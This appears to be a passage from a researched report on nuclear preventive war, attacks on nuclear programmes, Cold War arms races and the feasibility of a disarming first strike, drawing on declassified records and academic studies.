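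Scarcity therefore explains the first few years well but is a poor explanation for the later ones. Throughout the period, Europe remained in danger and there was no good plan for what would follow the bombing. Moral aversion probably mattered most after 1950, when the military case for attacking was strongest. It may also explain why preventive war was discussed in staff papers and indiscreet speeches but never became a plan that a president had to reject.

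The American atomic monopoly never amounted to a decisive lead, so American restraint is weak evidence of how a government would act if it could disarm its rival confidently and with few losses of its own. People sometimes cite it as proof that such a government would not abuse its lead. The monopoly also gave the United States little leverage. The Soviet Union refused the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its grip on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Truman sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, and some officials concluded that this quiet form of atomic diplomacy had worked, but the airlift is enough to explain why the blockade ended.

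### China's bomb, 1963–64

President Kennedy faced a much weaker opponent in China, which by the early 1960s had quarrelled with the Soviet Union. It had no nuclear weapons but was building facilities for them at a few remote sites. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to examine how seriously Washington considered attacking. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear China "intolerable". The director of the arms control agency remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy the sites. The records show that Washington drew up contingency plans, flew spy missions and approached two foreign governments, although Bundy later dismissed the idea of an attack as talk.

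The Soviet Union was the first of these. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban, ranging from propaganda to blockade, sabotage, air attack and the use of one tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay wrote in the cover note that open military force was unrealistic. An attack by the United States alone could bring retaliation and a wider war, while Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. Kennedy therefore told his envoy Averell Harriman to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow that July. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and suggested that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

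The US government then studied how to act without him. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid using American transport. Kennedy, who had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier, asked whether China would shoot down the planes. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

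The most influential opposition came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner who doubted that the danger was as large as Kennedy thought. His October 1963 study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. Chinese leaders would have strong reason to stay cautious because America could hit China with nuclear weapons, while China could not reach America. The National Security Archive notes that the study also acknowledged the bomb's real military value as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory. In the terms of the bargaining model, Johnson was saying that American odds in a future war would barely fall, so a preventive war would achieve little.

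In a second study, in April 1964, Johnson examined the attack itself. He thought it would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. He expected that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that much of the world would see the attack as a refusal to accept that a communist China existed. He also warned that the United States might not know about every site it needed to destroy.

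This last warning was better founded than Johnson knew. American analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, so they concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou. Johnson thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou might never be finished, but it had already begun producing weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. In August the intelligence agencies predicted that China would not test a bomb that year because it would not have enough plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. A raid on Baotou alone would have started a crisis with China without stopping the test.

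By then President Lyndon Johnson had decided to let the test happen unless war broke out with China for some other reason, as his senior advisers recommended on 15 September. They still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, but when Bundy raised it with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador replied that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was a few weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate, and he was also anxious to keep China out of the Vietnam War.

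George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Robert Johnson had underrated the threat. He pointed out that losing two or three of its biggest cities would hurt the United States more than it would hurt China. He was right that a small arsenal could eventually deter a large one, and by the 1980s China had missiles that could reach the American mainland. But an attack that delayed China's program by four or five years would not have prevented that. In the meantime, China did not use its bomb to threaten its neighbours in the way Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

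### The Soviet soundings of 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking China and sounded out the United States about it. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. More fighting followed, and the Soviet Union began using broadcasts to remind Chinese listeners of its nuclear rockets. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how Soviet bombers practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear sites in exercises that June.

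China now had nuclear weapons, but few nuclear states have ever been as exposed to a disarming first strike. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all of them vulnerable to a surprise attack.

On 18 August 1969, a Soviet diplomat, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr, 2001), identifies Davydov as a KGB officer. Soviet officials put similar questions to several foreign communist parties. The State Department called Davydov's query a curiosity and put the chance of an attack well below 50%. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". The surviving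 records don't show whether Moscow was preparing to attack, trying to frighten China into negotiating, or both.

State Department analysts thought a Soviet attack would be unwise because Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon and would risk a long war. Chinese leaders had little faith in their own nuclear force, so they counted on the risk of a long war to deter Moscow. They threatened to answer a nuclear strike with a huge conventional war that would tie down Soviet troops for years. As Gerson points out, this reversed the usual arrangement, in which a state uses nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. A similar threat had protected the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when its armies could have retaliated in Europe for an American bombing campaign.

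China had ignored the Soviet threats in the spring, but it began to take them seriously after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a strike. The threats led Beijing to agree to talks in September. Its leaders then convinced themselves, on very little evidence, that the Soviets would use the talks as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao and other leaders left the capital in October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

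Gerson considers the episode a rare success for nuclear coercion, but it also produced the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described. A false alarm that week could have given China a reason to launch first. The Soviets wanted to frighten China, but Gerson thinks China reacted much more strongly than they intended.

Gerson found nothing in the American archives to support the popular story that Washington prevented the war. In one version, published by a Chinese magazine in 2010, Nixon threatened to retaliate against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases if Moscow attacked. American officials had settled on neutrality, though Kissinger wanted to lean towards China. One member of his staff wrote that a limited war between China and the Soviet Union would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States.

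### Attacks that governments carried out

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states struck the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. The table lists the main ones from his survey and adds the 2025 strikes on Iran.

| Target | Attacker | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Allied forces and saboteurs | First raid failed; bombing in 1943 cost a few months; saboteurs sank a shipment in 1944 |
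| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1980 | Iran | Minor damage |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Reactor destroyed |
| Bushehr power plant, Iran, from 1984 | Iraq | Damage to an unfinished plant |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | United States | Heavy damage, but some sites escaped |
| Zaafaraniyah plant, Iraq, 1993 | United States | Set back one method of enriching uranium |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Reactor heavily damaged and never finished |
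| Iranian nuclear sites, 2025 | Israel and United States | Main enrichment sites badly damaged, but enriched uranium unaccounted for |

Most of these attacks took place during a war that had begun for other reasons, or were part of the long confrontation with Iraq after the Gulf War. They are weak evidence of whether fear of a future bomb can start a war. The Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007 are much better evidence, because each time Israel sent aircraft to destroy a single reactor and then stopped.

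The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, justified it by saying that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel. The raid destroyed the reactor, but it is much less clear whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb. France had supplied the reactor for civilian use and international inspectors had access to it, so diverting it to weapons would have been difficult. After the raid, Iraq put more people and money into enriching uranium at secret sites. In 1991 American bombers missed some of these facilities because American officials did not know where they were or that they existed.

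The raid may therefore have replaced a visible programme with a larger hidden one. *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann's study of whether bombing slows the spread of nuclear weapons, cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who calls the belief that the raid worked the "Osirak fallacy". Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The raid removed one route to a bomb but probably made Saddam Hussein more determined to find another. The 1991 war and the inspections after it ended the programme.

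Israel's attack on Syria is the clearest success. The reactor at Al Kibar, which North Korea had helped to build, was not yet running when Israeli aircraft hit it in September 2007. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have started again. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request to bomb the site. He later wrote that the mission would have been easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or justification would cause a severe backlash. But few governments condemned Israel. Syria's failure to rebuild was partly luck, since it had only one such site, depended on foreign help, and fell into civil war four years later.

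Iran was a much harder target, as Fuhrmann had said years before it was attacked. It had enrichment plants at Natanz and underground at Fordow, near Qom, a conversion plant at Isfahan, reactors, and thousands of trained staff. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. President Trump declared the sites obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been set back a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

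What survived the attack explains much of the difference. Before it, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. Afterwards, international inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was. Iran also restricted their access, so outsiders knew less about the programme than before the bombing. The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, as part of a much wider war. The second campaign suggests that the first had not given them lasting confidence that Iran could not build a bomb.

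Bombing can destroy a building that a programme depends on, and the delay is long if the programme has only one such building and cannot easily replace it. But the engineers keep their knowledge, and the target may also learn to spread out its facilities, dig deeper and keep inspectors away. That would leave the attacker with the kind of poor information that Debs and Monteiro blame for mistaken attacks.

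### What predicts an attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) provide the fullest statistical evidence in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They looked for what distinguished the pairs of states in these cases from pairs in which neither state considered an attack.

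A history of violent conflict between the two countries was a strong predictor, with an estimated effect of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, an estimate that far from zero would turn up only about once in 200 tries. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure. That rules out an arithmetic error but doesn't test the result on new cases.

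Dictatorships were also more likely to be targets. Every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, also considered building the bomb or built one. Fuhrmann thinks rivals see dictators as less predictable and less bound by rules. But Australia, Britain and France were also American allies, and no friendly state would have bombed them. Democracies with hostile neighbours have come close to being attacked. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered hitting Indian facilities in 1984, when they feared an Indian raid on their own enrichment plant at Kahuta.

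Most surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks on nuclear programmes. States that feel threatened enough seem willing to accept those risks. The case histories appear to show the opposite. The risks weighed heavily on Lyndon Johnson in 1964, and on the Clinton administration in 1994, when it considered bombing North Korean facilities but made a deal instead. India called off a raid on Kahuta partly because it expected international condemnation.

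The two kinds of evidence can be reconciled, because the dataset counts both attacks and serious consideration of attacks as positive cases. Kennedy's planning against China is included alongside the destruction of Osirak. The statistics therefore mainly show that a sense of threat leads a government to consider an attack. What it stands to lose may still decide whether it goes ahead. The wartime raids make the evidence harder to interpret, since a country already at war with its target has less retaliation left to fear.

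The data also have gaps that better statistics can't fill. The dataset leaves out states that the threat of attack deterred, programmes that no rival found, and attack plans that stayed secret. Historians know much more about American thinking in 1963 than about Soviet thinking in 1969 because the US government declassified its papers. Attackers also choose their targets. Israel bombed Iraq and Syria when each had one vital site, so those strikes can't be used to estimate the chances of success against a large, dispersed programme.

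Nuclear retaliation hardly features in this history, partly because Fuhrmann and Kreps looked only at targets without nuclear weapons. But a wider search finds few attacks on the nuclear facilities of states that had them. In Fuhrmann's survey, some Americans called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, and Libya wanted to bomb Dimona after the Osirak raid, but none of the three countries attacked. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, during a war it was losing, and missed.

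Timing is the most likely reason. A state that wants to stop a rival's bomb has a strong incentive to act before the bomb exists, when the rival can retaliate only with conventional forces. Even the threat of conventional retaliation has often been enough to deter an attack. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul in 1994, and for years Iran could threaten Israel through Hezbollah, the militia it armed in Lebanon. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024 and attacked Iran in June 2025.

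## When has fear of falling behind produced an arms race?

A government that fears a rival's new weapon is more likely to build more weapons of its own than to attack. In the five cases below, leaders believed that a rival was overtaking them or soon would.

| | What leaders feared | What the rival did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1906–12 | 17 to 21 German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | Germany had 10 | Britain outbuilt Germany, and talks on limits failed |
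| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Germany would have it first | Germany ran a small reactor project | The United States used the bomb on Japan |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | The Soviet Union would have it first | The Soviet Union was working on one, but more slowly | Both had it by 1955 |
| Long-range missiles, 1957–61 | Hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1961 or 1962 | The Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers in 1961 | Both sides built more than 1,000 |
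| Missile defence, 1960s–80s | A shield that would make a first strike safe | Neither side built one that could cover a country | A treaty in 1972, then a new dispute from 1983 |

### The Dreadnought race

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than earlier ones that it made every older fleet look obsolete. Britain had the largest of those fleets, so a rival could now start almost level with Britain.

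Germany had been expanding its navy since 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, hoping Britain would then accept Germany as an equal imperial power, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Germany moved to three large ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908, when Britain ordered only two.

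Late in 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, heard that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published timetable. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but now feared it would have 17, or even 21, against Britain's 18. The Admiralty first asked for six new ships, while Winston Churchill and David Lloyd George, two ministers who doubted its figures, thought four would be enough. A public campaign demanded eight, and the cabinet agreed after months of argument.

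Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports, which Lloyd George dismissed as contractors' gossip, were largely correct. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts months early, saying he did it to get a better price. But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that Germany would also finish the ships early. In 1906 its attaché in Berlin had reported that six German yards could each complete a battleship in two years. They took 36 to 40 months, partly because armour plate kept arriving late. British visitors could see the modern yards and gun factories but learned little about the delays.

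Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Five of Britain's eight extra ships weren't ready by then, but Britain had an ample margin without them. The Admiralty's reasoning, however, gave German reassurances little weight. As a Foreign Office clerk wrote in 1910, what mattered about the Germans was "what they can do when the need arises", not what they said they intended.

Germany feared instead that Britain would destroy its fleet before the fleet was strong enough to fight. The Royal Navy had set a precedent in 1807, when it attacked Copenhagen to keep the Danish fleet out of French hands. Late in 1904 Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, reportedly told King Edward VII that two British ships should go alongside each German one at Kiel and lead it away. The king replied that Fisher must be mad, but the minister in charge of the navy thought the proposal was serious.

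Dunley (2015), in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, found no sign that the Admiralty ever studied such an attack. He argues that Fisher wanted the story to reach Berlin and frighten the Germans out of risking a war. The story did frighten them. In December 1904 the German chancellor told the British ambassador that many Germans expected an attack. The Kaiser overruled his army chief and set aside troops to seize Denmark if war came, to keep the British out of the Baltic. He also sought an alliance with Russia.

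Dunley counts Fisher's threats as successful deterrence, because fear of the Royal Navy helped persuade the Kaiser to back down over Morocco in 1906. The threats did not slow German shipbuilding, which sped up that year and again in 1908. They can't be the main reason it sped up, since Tirpitz's plans were older, but they gave Germans who wanted a bigger navy a good argument.

Britain won the naval race with Germany because it could raise more money. In 1914 it had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Several attempts at an agreement failed, including a visit to Berlin in 1912 by Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane. Britain wanted to keep its superiority while spending less, and Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German naval office, would not accept that.

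### The race for the atomic bomb

For most of the Second World War, the Manhattan Project's leaders firmly believed they were racing Germany, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due.

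Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that he assumed German scientists were as clever and well informed as American ones. The German scientists did understand the possibilities, but they judged the work too difficult to finish during the war and thought nobody else would manage it either. The two programmes therefore diverged in the summer of 1942, when American fear was at its height. The United States moved from research to production. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* reports that Germany scrapped its weapons work that July. Some historians think Germany never had a bomb programme, only research on reactors.

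The British had concluded by the end of 1943 that a German bomb was unlikely. They had a spy in German scientific publishing, could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would require. General Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 but refused to treat the conclusion as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a team that followed the Allied armies to search German laboratories, reported that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945.

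Groves defended his caution after the war, and the Nuclear Museum quotes him as writing that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, any other assumption "would have been unsound and dangerous". A simple calculation shows why the argument was persuasive. Suppose that coming second would do a country 100 units of harm, that an unnecessary race would do it 5, and that racing prevents the larger harm. Racing is then worthwhile whenever the rival has more than a 5% chance of succeeding. Even intelligence that cuts the chance from 50% to 10% does not change the decision.

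A weapon developed out of fear of one country can end up being used against another. The Manhattan Project began mainly as a way to deter a German bomb, but by 1944 it was becoming a way to attack Japan, which had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, once it was clear that there was no race with Germany. The others stayed for reasons that included the hope of ending the war sooner.

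### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started an argument in Washington about how to regain the lead. One proposal was the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that the bomb could obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. On 30 October the committee unanimously recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Most members argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and used it. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi objected to the weapon itself, calling it almost a weapon of genocide. Three of the five commissioners agreed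 with the committee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*.

Truman wanted to know whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers thought it eventually could, and on 31 January 1950 he announced, in deliberately dull wording, that work would continue on all types of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

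Nobody in either country yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb of the size the commission had described. American scientists found a workable design in 1951 and tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. In August 1953 it tested one that yielded about 400 kilotons, slightly less than the largest American fission bomb. It first tested a bomb of the more powerful American type in November 1955. The United States was therefore about three years ahead, although many officials had thought it might lose the race.

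In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York compared the American and Soviet programmes and judged that the committee that opposed developing the bomb, and was overruled, had been basically correct. On this view, the United States could have waited until after the Soviet test of 1953 to start and lost little, because it already had over a thousand atomic bombs.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, made the best argument on the other side. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on regardless. If he was right, delaying the American bomb would not have prevented the Soviet one. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, except that being second for a year or two would probably not have been a disaster.

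### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it put the first satellite into orbit. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have enough missiles to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. American intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated how many it would have.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
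|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Early 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in place |

The range of 140 to 200 comes from a declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department, in which the Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of the range. The revision to 10 to 25 is in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also published by the State Department. Even 10 to 25 may have been too many. According to another estimate the department published, analysts later decided that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM, the SS-6, on just four launchers at a single complex. The SS-6 was large and awkward to operate, and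 Soviet leaders chose to wait for better missiles.

The 1958 forecasts were of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but many people read them as predictions of actual production. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In late 1959, according to the CIA (1975), analysts began to count launchers instead of missiles, which made the forecasts more realistic but started a long dispute with the Air Force. British analysts had almost the same raw intelligence but made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, because they made different assumptions about what the Soviet Union wanted. They did worse on its shorter-range missiles, which the Americans estimated well and which posed a real threat to Western Europe.

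The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, accepts that the estimates contributed to the scare but denies that they caused it. It attributes the scare instead to the way Soviet missile tests and space flights affected analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, but public alarm did begin before the highest forecasts appeared.

President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from spy flights that he wanted to keep secret. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up the American missile programmes soon after taking office. The September 1961 estimate did not stop the expansion, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. There was a good reason to build such a force, since it was much harder to destroy in a first strike than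 the bombers were. But that purpose did not require 1,000 Minutemen, and the Soviet Union was by then far behind.

The Soviet Union responded by sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 and then by building ICBMs in large numbers. American analysts expected it to have 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States. American fear of a missile gap that did not exist in 1960 helped produce an arms race later in the decade.

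### Missile defence, from the 1972 treaty to "Star Wars"

By Schelling's reasoning, a missile shield makes striking first less dangerous, because it can stop the few enemy missiles that survive the attack. A shield can therefore frighten a rival more than another hundred missiles would. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow. American analysts also suspected that a much larger system, the Tallinn line, was designed to shoot down missiles, but it turned out to be for defense against aircraft.

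The United States prepared for the worst by putting several warheads on each missile to overwhelm any defence. By 1970, most analysts had decided that the Soviet Tallinn line was no threat to these missiles, but the United States deployed them that year anyway. The Soviet Union did the same a few years later. Each side could now aim several warheads at each enemy silo with a single missile, which made both sides' silos less safe.

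The United States and the Soviet Union stopped their race in missile defences with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each of them two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They cut this to one site each in 1974. They could agree because extra warheads were cheaper than extra interceptors, so neither expected to win. Satellites could also detect the large radars that a national defence would need. The United States shut its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it.

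In March 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles useless. Critics called it "Star Wars". Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, accused the United States of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. American officials argued that the Soviet Union was doing similar research, and the Pentagon published drawings of a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan that it thought might be able to attack satellites. When American scientists and congressmen visited the site in 1989, they found lasers much too weak to be weapons.

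The American missile-defence programme was also much further from success than either side's rhetoric implied. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to find out whether laser and particle-beam defences could work. Soviet scientists had already advised their government that decoys and extra missiles would defeat such a system and cost much less than the system itself.

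Even so, the prospect of a shield disrupted diplomacy for years. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on confining the American research to laboratories. A treaty banning the two countries' land-based missiles of shorter and intermediate range became possible only when he dropped that condition in 1987, and they signed it that December. This timing suggests that the programme did not push the Soviet Union into making concessions, although some of Reagan's supporters believe it did. The United States closed the initiative in 1993 without having deployed a shield.

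### Were the fears always exaggerated?

These five cases are famous partly because the fears were badly wrong or had serious consequences, so they can't show how often governments overestimate their rivals. Underestimates are common too. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it did so in 1949. After overestimating Soviet missiles during the missile gap, American forecasters began to underestimate them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared forecasts from the 1960s with the number of ICBMs the Soviet Union later built, and found that nearly all the forecasts were too low.

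Some of the threats were also real. Tirpitz intended his fleet to put pressure on Britain, and he might have succeeded if Britain had kept ordering two ships a year. Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue one. Britain and the United States were each right about their rival's aim but overestimated how fast it was progressing.

The size of the error still matters, because a government that believes it has two years is less likely to wait for better intelligence or try to negotiate than one that believes it has five. Once a government commits to a programme, the programme gains supporters and purposes that do not depend on the original fear. This happened with the Manhattan Project in 1944, the Minuteman force in 1961 and multiple warheads in 1970.

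### Do arms races lead to war?

None of the Cold War arms races ended in a war between the superpowers. The Anglo-German naval race was followed by war, but the 1914-1918-online article argues that the race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914, because Britain had clearly won it by then. The race contributed indirectly by leaving each country distrustful of the other, and losing it added to German leaders' panic about their country's future.

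Political scientists have tried to settle the question by taking a large set of military disputes and comparing how often they became wars when the two countries had been in an arms race and when they had not. Michael Wallace published the first well-known result in 1979, which showed a very strong connection. Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with a different measure and found almost none. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures and sets of disputes to find out why their results differed. The last row of the table uses more recent data on confrontations between rival states.

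| | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, major powers | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Recent data | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result was too strong because it relied heavily on the two world wars, which he split into many separate pairs of countries, and because his measure could count one country's build-up as a race. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as Diehl's about three times in ten, but one as large as Sample's only about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that removing the disputed world war pairs barely changed her result.

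Disputes that follow an arms race are about three times as likely to become wars as other disputes, but roughly three-quarters of them do not. In Sample's data, more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

The numbers also don't show that the arms race caused the war. Two countries hostile to each other are more likely both to arm and to fight, so hostility could explain the whole pattern. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl 1998) made this objection to Sample and asked for studies that could separate a direct effect from an indirect or spurious one.

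In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 75 years of military budgets and found that higher spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly lowered it in the long run, mainly by discouraging civil wars. (This is Joao Monteiro, not the Nuno Monteiro who wrote with Debs.) When wars happened, higher spending made them deadlier. The study is evidence against the idea that every build-up is dangerous, but it measures spending, and a country can spend more without racing anyone. It also offers little evidence about a sudden technical lead, which could frighten a rival long before it showed up in a defence budget.

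## Could one state destroy or block all of a rival's nuclear weapons?

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker has to find its weapons, destroy nearly all of them within minutes, keep launch orders from reaching the rest, and shoot down whatever the rival still fires. No state can do all of this to Russia or the United States today, but better sensors, guidance and computing have made most of the steps easier than in the Cold War. Scholars disagree about whether AI could let an attacker carry out all the steps together before the rival developed countermeasures.

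### How reliable would the attack have to be?

Suppose the rival has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each one.

Missile defences can make up for some of the first strike's misses. If they stop 80% of the warheads that surviving launchers fire, each launcher the rival had before the strike has only a 1% chance of landing a warhead, and the chance that no warhead gets through rises to about 37%.

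| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives | Chance that nothing gets through if defences stop 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

A small arsenal is much easier to destroy. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers has a 36% chance of destroying them all. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press therefore argue, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be destabilising, because each cut leaves fewer targets for an attacker whose non-nuclear weapons keep improving.

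In the table, each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', but in a real attack many failures would have a common cause. Suppose a single program interprets all the satellite pictures, with a 95% chance of finding every launcher and a 5% chance of finding none. Five launchers still survive on average, but the attacker now has a 95% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, up from 0.6%, and a 5% chance of destroying none.

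Correlated failures therefore make a perfect strike more likely and a failed strike far worse. But if a shared fault has a 10% chance of ruining the attack, better weapons cannot raise the chance of success above 90%. An attacker that has never carried out such a strike cannot reliably know whether the chance of a shared fault is 1% or 30%.

How many surviving enemy weapons a government would accept is a political question, and Winter-Levy described two views of it to 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do so much damage that destroying the rest would achieve little. US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes the second view might attempt an imperfect strike if it thought nuclear war was coming anyway, so the 99.9% standard applies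 mainly to an attack in peacetime.

### Silos

Missiles in silos are the easiest nuclear weapons to find, but the silos' concrete protected them well for most of the Cold War. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now.

Press makes a similar comparison for land-based missiles in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. Two American warheads aimed at one Russian silo had a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and would have about a 96% chance today. The best American missile of the mid-1980s typically missed by 183 metres. By 2010 the typical miss was 90 to 120 metres, and better fuzes have since had roughly the same effect as reducing it to 60 metres.

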